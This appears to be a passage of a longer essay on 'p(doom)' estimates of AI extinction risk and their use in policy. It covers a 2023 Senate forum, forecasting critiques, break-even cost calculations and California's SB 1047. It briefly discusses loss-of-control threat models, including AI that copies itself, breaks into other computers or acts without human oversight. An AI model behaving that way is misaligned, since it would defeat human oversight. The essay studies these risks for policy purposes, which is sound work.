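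In his prepared opening, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer promised to discuss the risks in "concrete and sober terms" and said that the aim was not to cause panic. He asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly pathogen, how many more breakthroughs superintelligence would require, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down. He did not ask for a probability anywhere in the statement. He also asked the participants to find new analogies instead of the usual comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons.

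Miller reports that Schumer opened the session by asking all seventeen people for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for AGI, in thirty seconds or less. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), which cites people in the room, gives a similar account. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up but declined to give his own p(doom). One participant called the experience "kind of surreal."

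As reported, the question did not specify an outcome, a date, or whether to assume that somebody builds AGI. "p(hope)" is even vaguer. Each participant had half a minute to give two numbers and explain what they meant. But Schumer asked everyone the same question, including the skeptics, so he sought a wider range of views than a senator who quotes one famous scientist.

The answers were "all over the place," according to Axios, and some people declined to give one. No complete list is public, but a few participants described their answers to Miller. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about uncontrollable AI, gave a figure in the double digits but didn't think it very useful to be more exact. He said the risk was unacceptably high whether it was a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) or Russian roulette (about 17%,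 with one bullet in six chambers). His view of policy therefore doesn't depend on which of these figures is right.

Russell rejected the question. He told Miller that the threat of doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem," because people were deciding what would happen, not just predicting it like the weather. Hawley had said something similar in May, when he left it to Congress and the public whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Russell's objection is good if a listener treats p(doom) as fixed. But a decision-maker still needs some idea of how likely disaster is under each option, and Bengio's factor of 100 was such a comparison.

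Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the technology policy think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), also avoided giving a number. She said her p(doom) for AGI was about the same as for other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator, a comparison that implies a tiny probability.

Several people answered zero. Russell said that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI, and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited them to discuss extreme risk. This is one participant's recollection, and he strongly disagreed with them. Nobody outside the room can check it without a list of answers. The pattern also wouldn't prove that money had shaped their views, since people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. But an answer of exactly zero is hard to defend, because no evidence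 could change the mind of someone who believed it. These participants probably meant only that the risk was too small to worry about.

Schumer came away somewhat reassured. He told reporters that some participants were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected, though attendees described a clear divide to the Washington Examiner (*'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*). A panel with fewer investors, or more people from organizations like MIRI, would probably have sounded more frightening, even if expert opinion as a whole were the same.

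Senator Schumer listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). He said that (1) AI had great promise but posed immediate and long-term risks, (2) open-source competition might help safety if leading developers took a more open approach, (3) government had to prevent a race to the bottom, and (4) research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, was "key to decreasing existential risk." He gave no figure, but the last point implies a risk above zero, so anyone who had answered zero that morning could hardly have agreed with it.

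Young told reporters that it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level," but that there were many gradations in between. He wanted a vocabulary and a method for measuring them, which an undefined p(doom) does not provide.

### The written statements

The participants who had several pages to explain their views mostly described the risk in words, and these verbal probabilities leave much room for interpretation.

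Bourgon makes the most alarming claims. In *Written statement* (2023), he argues that developers will probably soon build AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, and that nobody understands current systems well enough to control such AI. If developers build it before solving alignment, he writes, the "most likely outcome" is human extinction. Strictly, this means only that extinction is more likely than any other single outcome, but most readers would take it to mean more than 50%. His wording also varies. In the summary, he predicts that a loss of control "will result" from building such AI with anything like current knowledge, but he later calls it the "likely outcome" without strong global controls.

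The written claim is consistent with the vaguer "double digits" that Bourgon gave aloud, because it assumes that developers go ahead without a solution, while an overall p(doom) also allows for the chance that researchers solve alignment or governments intervene. The statement proposes such interventions, including licenses for advanced AI development, a registry of AI chips and an international coalition to prevent smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe.

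Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, warns policymakers to remain clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims." She defines existential harm more carefully than Bourgon does, as harm that would annihilate humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Her main argument is historical. Before the Large Hadron Collider started operating near Geneva, people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and halting physics research because of that fear would have been a mistake. She concludes that talk of "God-like AI" belongs to a long line of fears that scientists have acquired a power beyond their control.

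Bourgon also argues from past cases, but chooses different ones. He quotes Hinton's observation that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, and notes that humans have driven many other species to extinction without hating them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often a new kind of event happens. The risk looks negligible if AGI is compared to the collider, and very high if it is compared to the arrival of a more intelligent species. Neither comparison is close. Physicists could reassure people about the collider because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years, but AI researchers have no such natural experiment. And humans, unlike AI, were not designed to be useful to the animals they displaced.

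Omaar accepts that policymakers can't know which experts are right, and proposes an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it and prepare a plan in case somebody builds it. Bourgon would probably object that a plan for use after AGI is detected would come too late.

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio takes a position between these two, though much closer to Bourgon's. He writes that all the academic work he knows of suggests that catastrophic outcomes are "a distinct possibility, not a remote one." This wording fits the 20% he gave elsewhere that year, but also 5% or 50%. Neither Miller nor Axios reported his answer to Schumer, so it is unclear whether the senators heard the 20% from him.

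Bengio's main recommendation is that developers of potentially catastrophic AI demonstrate that it will be safe before they fully train and deploy it, as drug companies must do for new medicines. This doesn't require a numerical estimate of the risk. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, makes the same proposal and calls further progress toward AGI with current levels of safety an "unacceptable risk." His summary repeats the extinction warning from his July testimony but omits the word "potential" before "catastrophic risks."

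Putting the burden of proof on developers appeals to legislators because Congress could do it without choosing between experts who put p(doom) at zero and experts who put it at 50%. But a regulator would eventually have to decide how much evidence was enough. Russell's nuclear example suggests that the standard might itself be a maximum probability that the developer must prove it can meet. In December he proposed starting with specific things that AI systems must never do, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers.

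Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who heads the investment firm AI Fund, also dismissed the danger in words rather than figures. The heading of his statement begins "AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses" and goes on to mention "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe." "Overhyped" means that other people overstate the risk, but a reader can't tell how far Ng disagreed with them without knowing both his estimate and theirs.

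### The Senate roadmap

In May 2024 the four hosts, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for AI policy. Five months earlier, Schumer had given seventeen people thirty seconds each to state their p(doom). The roadmap's introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that led the senators to form the group. The roadmap also acknowledges that people disagree about what AGI is, and encourages Senate committees to define it with the help of experts, assess how likely it is and how great its risks would be, and base policy on the results. This resembles splitting p(doom) into the chance that AGI arrives and the chance that it then ends in disaster, although "great" could refer to the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood.

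## The dispute over whether such figures should guide policy

The Senate roadmap didn't explain how committees should assess the likelihood of AGI or its risks. Two months later, in July 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction well enough for a government to act on the result. They object to governments restricting AI on the basis of such forecasts, but not to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions. They also largely agree that a unique event can have a probability.

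A forecaster can try to convince a skeptic that a probability estimate is sound by pointing to similar past events, working from a reliable model of how the event would happen, or asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of these works for extinction by AI.

### Reasons a government can defend

Narayanan and Kapoor think people in the AI debate have stopped asking for evidence behind risk estimates, because a percentage looks like the output of a method even when it is a guess. If someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting on it. A government imposes its decisions on people who disagree, so it has to be able to explain them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that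 reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on the open release of AI models, which would mostly burden the people and companies that benefit from open models.

This is a strong objection to a bare figure. The finding in Sanders' bill quotes Hinton's 10 to 20% without his reasoning, and a builder who lost work because of the moratorium could fairly ask where the number came from. The principle is less helpful in deciding what to do instead. Leaving AI companies alone also exposes people to a risk, and many of them could reasonably reject the claim that it is tiny. Governments act on contested forecasts whenever they prepare for a war or a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor address this in a note by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. A reader who thinks developers should have to prove their products safe, as Bengio and Russell told senators in 2023,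 would put that burden on the developers instead.

### Reference classes

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class of similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, of the same age and with the same type of car. Someone always has to choose the reference class, and the choice matters more for some events than for others. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, estimates of car accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurance company. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

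People have proposed estimating the risk of extinction by AI from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The difficulty of choosing a comparison had already appeared at Schumer's forum, where Omaar compared AGI to a particle accelerator and Bourgon compared it to the arrival of a more intelligent species. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay proposes encounters between peoples with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. Those encounters may be a reason to worry, but it is hard to derive a percentage from them.

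A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice. Laplace's rule of succession is an old formula for the chance of something that has never happened in n previous trials:

1/(n + 2).

Suppose AI is one more powerful invention, and humanity has survived all the earlier ones. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a risk of 8.3% if we count ten earlier inventions and 0.1% if we count a thousand, and there is no correct number to count. The count also can't include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be alive to record it.

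Plenty of data wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of attacks falls regularly as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. The blogger advises against taking this figure seriously. The trend holds across a roughly thousandfold range of death tolls, and the estimate extends it by another factor of ten million. A very slight curve in the trend could make the estimate a thousand times smaller, and the slope changed considerably during the fifty years. Records of deaths from AI would be even less useful, because people mostly fear systems that don't exist yet.

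So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that past cases can't supply a number. This makes the risk uncertain, though, and doesn't make it small.

### Models of how it could happen

People can estimate the risk of some disasters that have never happened in recorded history. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, help estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because asteroids are a purely physical system, whereas the risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do. Even with asteroids, as titotal points out, nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether people would deflect one.

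Engineers use probabilities to regulate machines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper on limits for acceptable risk, cites aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study divided a catastrophic nuclear reactor failure into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates.

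In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to examine whether these methods could work for AI. They found no consensus on the state of the art. The nuclear method requires engineers to list in advance the ways a system can fail, and nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI working in an open-ended environment. One adapted method gives broad bands of risk instead of a single probability such as p(doom), and records the assumptions behind them. A legislator could learn more from that than from a bare percentage.

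Economists have run into the same obstacle. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four component probabilities but reports no known expert estimates for any of them. It uses rough guesses instead and makes no predictions.

Multiplying guessed probabilities can also produce large errors. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, which gives about 1.6% (0.5⁶). titotal suspects that Silver overlooked the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a similar criticism of models in which AI destroys humanity only if several layers of protection all fail. Four independent layers, each with a 50% chance of failure, would give a risk of about 6%.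 Grossi argues that relationships between the layers make the risk higher than it first appears. Leaving a layer out of the model, however, overstates the risk.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that advanced AI involves both events that people can list but can't assign probabilities to and events they can't conceive of. A forecaster can add a few percentage points to an estimate for "something else," but no model can determine how many to add.

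Official assessments have mostly not given a probability. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first in a series that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, called quantitative methods for assessing general-purpose AI "very nascent." The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the probability of losing control of AI as "particularly contested." Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that expert opinion on this probability "varies greatly," and their chapter on loss of control gives no figure. Bengio, who chairs the project, gave his own estimate of 20% in 2023.

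Bengio and colleagues also report that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviors. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation and nuclear power. Narayanan, Hinton and Russell were senior advisers to the report, and Kapoor belonged to its writing group. The report doesn't necessarily represent any one contributor's opinion, but it suggests that people who disagree about the size of the risk can agree that it hasn't been measured.

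However, it draws a different lesson than the 2024 essay does. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may produce ineffective or harmful policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues add that managing a possible loss of control could require a lot of preparation despite the uncertainty.

Two other assessments are similarly cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science." *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that governance "cannot solely rest on probabilistic risk assessment" and recommends that regulators keep monitoring regardless of what the current evidence suggests.

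### Trusting the forecaster

Without past cases or a model, a probability is somebody's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and note how widely they vary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or lower, and another quarter put it at 12% or higher. The participants' written explanations contained much the same speculation as anyone else's, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

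Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record is enough reason to trust an unexplained forecast of extinction, though people often trust other forecasts on that basis. Someone who predicts elections well may not be good at predicting AI disasters, and nobody can check an extinction forecast afterward. They also argue that exaggerating rare risks barely hurts a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring methods.

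Narayanan and Kapoor support this last claim with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too, but never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F was 95% likely to have the better score.

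That number is so large because F and G answer different questions, so luck accounts for most of the difference in their scores. If they answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, because G expects ten of the events to happen and only about five do. Organizers would struggle to write 1,000 good questions about rare events, but the exaggeration can be detected in principle. It remains doubtful whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, and this is probably the better objection.

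The tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts, so the forecasts can be scored without waiting until 2100. The method has worked well for forecasts about Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that participants will copy the last published median when there is little evidence to find.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will transform the world, and that belief can easily lead them to think it will go badly. Many forecasters belong to or overlap with the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge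 that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but do not discuss them.

titotal includes errors in both directions. A person who has seen a film about killer robots may overestimate the risk, and one who expects the future to resemble the present may underestimate it. Modesty can mislead as well. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might say 5% for a Yellowstone supereruption in the next fifty years, to avoid sounding overconfident, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

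In the wording experiment with college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 2% when the researchers asked for a percentage and 1 in 30 million when they asked for odds. At least one of those answers must be wrong by a factor of hundreds. titotal concludes that such estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. More deliberation may not help much. When Kauk had language models reason for longer, their estimates barely changed, while their stated uncertainty grew, mostly toward higher risk.

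### In defense of numbers

Forecasters reply that everyone in this debate is making predictions, including people who refuse to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible," and they say restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. The second claim is a forecast about an unprecedented situation, and readers can't tell how confident the two are in it. "Negligible" could mean 1% to one person and one in a million to another.

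A stated probability also commits the speaker to something that others can check. Suppose a skeptic puts doom at one in a million, and puts the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the national power grid at 1%. If the attack happens, how far can he consistently raise his estimate? By the rules of probability,

P(doom | attack) ≤ P(doom) / P(attack),

so he can go no higher than 1 in 10,000. If he announces 1 in 100 after learning only about the attack, his earlier numbers were inconsistent. A worried person who began with a 10% chance of doom and an 80% chance of the attack can't go above 12.5%, because she expected the attack all along. Words like "unlikely" don't commit anyone to this extent.

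Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high for the label, and they take the episode as evidence that percentages don't communicate much. But if Khan had called herself an optimist without giving a number, nobody would have noticed the problem.

Numbers also make it easier to follow changes of opinion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while newspapers carried confident articles on both sides. This example doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor directly, because they accept forecasting in geopolitics, where people soon find out who was right. They would also use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic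 effects if the questions were clear. In 2024 the Metaculus forecast was a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on exams.

Narayanan and Kapoor's sharpest critics accept that the estimates are unreliable, but ask why that should favor leaving AI alone. One reader, commenting on their essay, asks whether uncertainty also counts against inaction. If nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, and policies should make sense whether it turns out to be high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the costs of restrictions are certain and the benefits only speculative. That is a good reason to compare them, but doing so requires at least a rough idea of how likely the disaster is.

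### Break-even probabilities

How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the policy. A legislator who would vote for a bill at any p(doom) between 10% and 90%, and who finds no estimate outside that range credible, has no use for a more exact number. She only needs to know whether the risk is above or below some threshold. Bourgon's comparison with coin flips and Russian roulette followed the same reasoning.

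The threshold is the break-even probability, the lowest probability of disaster at which a policy is worth its cost. Let p be the probability of disaster without the policy and L the loss if it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, gives the standard starting point, which is that the expected loss equals the probability times the average loss if the event occurs, or pL. If the policy removes a fraction f of the risk, it saves pfL on average. If it costs C, it is worth adopting when pfL > C, or

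p > C / (fL).

Take a disaster that kills 340 million people, about the population of the United States, and value each life at $13 million. The loss is $4.42 quadrillion. A policy costs $100 billion and removes 1% of the risk, so it would cut a 5% risk to 4.95%. The break-even probability is

$100 billion / (0.01 × $4.42 quadrillion) ≈ 0.23%.

If the policy removes only 0.1% of the risk, the break-even probability rises to about 2.3%. The assumed value of a life matters much less. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that U.S. policymakers use around $10 million, which would raise the break-even probability from 0.23% to 0.29%.

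The same formula shows how effective the $100 billion policy has to be for someone who believes a given estimate.

| Estimate | p | Smallest share of the risk the policy must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, lower end | 10% | 0.023% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 survey | 5% | 0.045% |
| Median expert, tournament | 3% | 0.075% |
| Median superforecaster, tournament | 0.38% | 0.6% |
| Skeptics in the 2023 follow-up project | 0.12% | 1.9% |
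| LeCun, as listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* | below 0.01% | more than 23% |
| College graduates asked for odds | 1 in 30 million | impossible |

If the policy removes 1% of the risk, even the median superforecaster should support it. If it removes 0.1%, the median expert should still support it, but the median superforecaster should oppose it. So a tenfold disagreement about how much risk the policy removes matters slightly more than the roughly eightfold gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk.

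The estimates in the table cover different outcomes and periods, and the calculation does not account for when the deaths would happen. If they happened fifty years from now and the government discounted future losses by 3% a year, the 0.23% threshold would rise to about 1%, and the median superforecaster's estimate would no longer be high enough to justify the policy. Counting deaths outside the United States would lower the threshold by a factor of more than 20.

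Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which can make the loss so large that almost any chance of preventing it justifies any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. They are right to be suspicious, but the threshold in the worked example is below 1% even without counting future generations.

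Jones, an economist at Stanford, also leaves them out in most of his calculations and still reaches large sums. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. He compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile.

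The cost C can also be enormous. Russell told senators in 2023 that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. A permanent worldwide ban that gave up that much and removed all the risk would be worth its cost only if p were above about 13%, with each of 8 billion lives valued at $13 million. That threshold is within Hinton's range and far above the survey median. A temporary pause would cost much less but would probably also remove less of the risk.

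In slides from 2025, Jones weighs a one-time risk of extinction against the benefits of much faster growth. People with a common, fairly mild aversion to risk should accept up to a 33% chance that AI kills everyone. More cautious people should accept 2% or less, because extra consumption is worth little to them once they are rich. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even the cautious should accept about 25%. The acceptable risk therefore varies more than tenfold among people who agree on p(doom).

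### How much a policy would help

Most of this depends on f, which the estimates in the table don't measure. Jones acknowledges this condition, writing that the spending could be justified "depending on the effectiveness of such investment." Bengio told senators in July 2023 that regulation could make rogue AI a hundred times less likely, which would mean removing 99% of the risk (f = 99%). If he was right, a $100 billion policy would be worthwhile at any risk above about 1 in 44,000, and nearly everyone in the debate should support it.

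Evidence about f is scarce. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that there was still little evidence of how well current risk management works in practice. The baseline for measuring improvement is also unclear. A reader of the 2024 essay pointed out in a comment that companies try to make AI controllable anyway because customers want products that do as they are told, so nobody can observe a world with AI and no safety work. Christiano had the same trouble defining "no effort".

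A policy can also have a negative f. A moratorium in one country might move development to less careful companies elsewhere, and a ban on open models might keep outside researchers from finding dangerous flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor believe restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, though they leave the argument for a later essay. If f is negative, so is pfL, and the policy fails at every value of p and does more damage the higher p is. Two senators could both accept Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% and vote in opposite ways on the data center moratorium, each believing the other's vote made extinction more likely.

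When nobody knows whether a policy would help or backfire, the formula uses the policy's average effect. If the $100 billion policy has a 60% chance of removing 1% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 1%, it removes 0.2% on average, and its break-even probability is about 1.1%. If the two chances are equal, the average is zero, and no p(doom) would justify the expense.

Multiplying the average risk of disaster (p) by the average fraction of it that a policy removes (f) can mislead if p and f are related. For example, there might be a 50% chance that AI is very hard to control, in which case the risk is 9.9% and the policy achieves nothing. Otherwise, the risk is 0.1% and the policy removes a tenth of it. The average p and the average f are both 5%, so multiplying them gives a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. The true average reduction is 0.005 points, fifty times smaller. Someone who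 multiplied a survey's median p by an expert's best guess at f would miss this difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation fits into the same framework. Let B be the benefits a policy would have even if AI posed no risk of extinction. It is worth adopting when

B + pfL > C.

If B alone exceeds C, legislators can ignore p(doom), as long as the policy doesn't increase the risk. Better defenses against cyberattacks might qualify. Such policies suit a legislature whose members can't agree on a number, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly recommends looking for measures that work under many different assumptions. But a government that adopted only such policies would forgo protection that is useful only in a disaster, such as a stockpile of vaccine against a disease that may never appear.

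## Laws that define catastrophe without a probability, 2024 to 2026

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on AI catastrophe, in February 2024. Legislators were already working on it when Narayanan and Kapoor published their objections to extinction forecasts that July. The bill gave exact figures for computing power, money and reporting deadlines, but described likelihood only in phrases such as "unreasonable risk." California's later law on the subject does much the same.

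### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it in late August, covered AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers had to guard against four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
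- the same losses from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

Extinction would meet the bill's definition of critical harm, but so would a $500 million cyberattack that killed nobody. A p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a critical harm, which is at least as high as the chance that AI causes extinction in a way the bill covers and could be far higher.

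The bill's computing threshold was a substitute for a direct measure of danger, and it was set above the models that had already been tested. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to two investment firms that opposed the bill, Wiener (2024) wrote that no publicly released model had used 10²⁶ operations and that tests of existing models had found no ability to cause critical harm.

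Legislative staff knew the bill's threshold was rough. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for members before a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged it "Possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. It added that models ten times larger might be harmless and that smaller ones might one day be dangerous. The committee's solution was to let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027. Only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, so a dangerous model could fall outside the law if training became cheap enough.

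Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not release one that did. To judge a developer's care, a court could consider the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar companies' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter in places. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a March version in which a developer could avoid many duties only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. In June the Assembly committee proposed removing that exemption and requiring every covered developer to have a plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. By August the standard was reasonable care, so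 a careful developer could comply and still suffer a disaster. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, calls reasonable care the default in common law.

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) asked Wiener what counts as an unreasonable risk and who decides. He pointed to negligence law, under which courts already judge whether companies have acted reasonably. He said his aim was "Not to eliminate the risk but to try to reduce it."

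Negligence law doesn't avoid probabilities, though. Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < PL.

If a precaution removes only part of the risk, P is the reduction in probability, and the formula becomes the break-even calculation for a policy. A $1 million precaution against a $500 million loss is worth taking if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 0.2 percentage points. A court that reasoned this way would need at least a rough probability, and might have to ask expert witnesses for the kind of estimate the legislature left out.

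The bill also required developers to send the attorney general an annual assessment of the risk that their safety plan was insufficient to prevent critical harm. A company could have stated that risk as a percentage, but apparently a word such as "low" would also have met the requirement.

### Extinction in the fight over SB 1047

The bill's findings mention weapons of mass destruction but not extinction. The Assembly committee's staff analysis does mention extinction. It opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction," and the staff repeat the phrase when they praise the bill as a strong framework. They also quote the 2023 statement in which Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and others called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Several of the signatories had publicly given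 percentages by the time of the analysis, but the staff quoted none of those figures.

Wiener told Piper, "I'm not a doomer in any respect." In August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), wrote to him that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. She cited a paper on open models by Kapoor and colleagues. In his reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that "Terminator"-style risks "are not the focus of this legislation." He worried about new pathogens and about cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banks, and described these harms as catastrophic "though not necessarily existential."

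Wiener had good reason to be careful, because opponents used his supporters' beliefs about extinction against the bill. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks runs. In a post reproduced by Weekly Digest, the critic Daniel Jeffries called Hendrycks "incredibly dangerous" and put Hendrycks's p(doom) at 80%. From the New World, a blog, attacked the "baseless, non-empirical concerns" of rich donors who believed in human extinction. Critics treated a high p(doom) as a reason to distrust the person who held it. This is a weak argument against the bill, since someone who thought extinction impossible could still want companies to test whether their models help people make pathogens. But it was effective enough that Wiener spent part of the campaign answering it. He told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is."

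Supporters cited survey percentages rather than probabilities of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) reported that 59% of California voters backed the bill and 20% opposed it. After the veto, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority and 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI in the hands of dangerous groups. These results appear to come from Grace's 2023 survey, which also found a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. The press release doesn't mention that estimate. The share of researchers who are worried is easier to defend than a probability because it only describes how they answered.

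### Newsom's demand for evidence

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to the state senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities," and wrote that state regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science."

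He did not explain what evidence would have been enough. A trajectory analysis presumably means measuring how fast AI is improving and projecting the trend, so he must have thought legislators could act on harms that had not yet happened. He also thought the bill's thresholds were misplaced because small, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, but he offered no evidence for this claim, which is also a forecast.

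Wiener's office called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd." The two sides were partly talking about different evidence. Wiener could cite tests in which models gave increasingly useful help with biology, while Lofgren was right that nobody had recorded mass casualties. Such tests show what a model can do, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe also requires estimates of how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed, and what other defenses would stop them.

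### How a legislature might weigh remote risks

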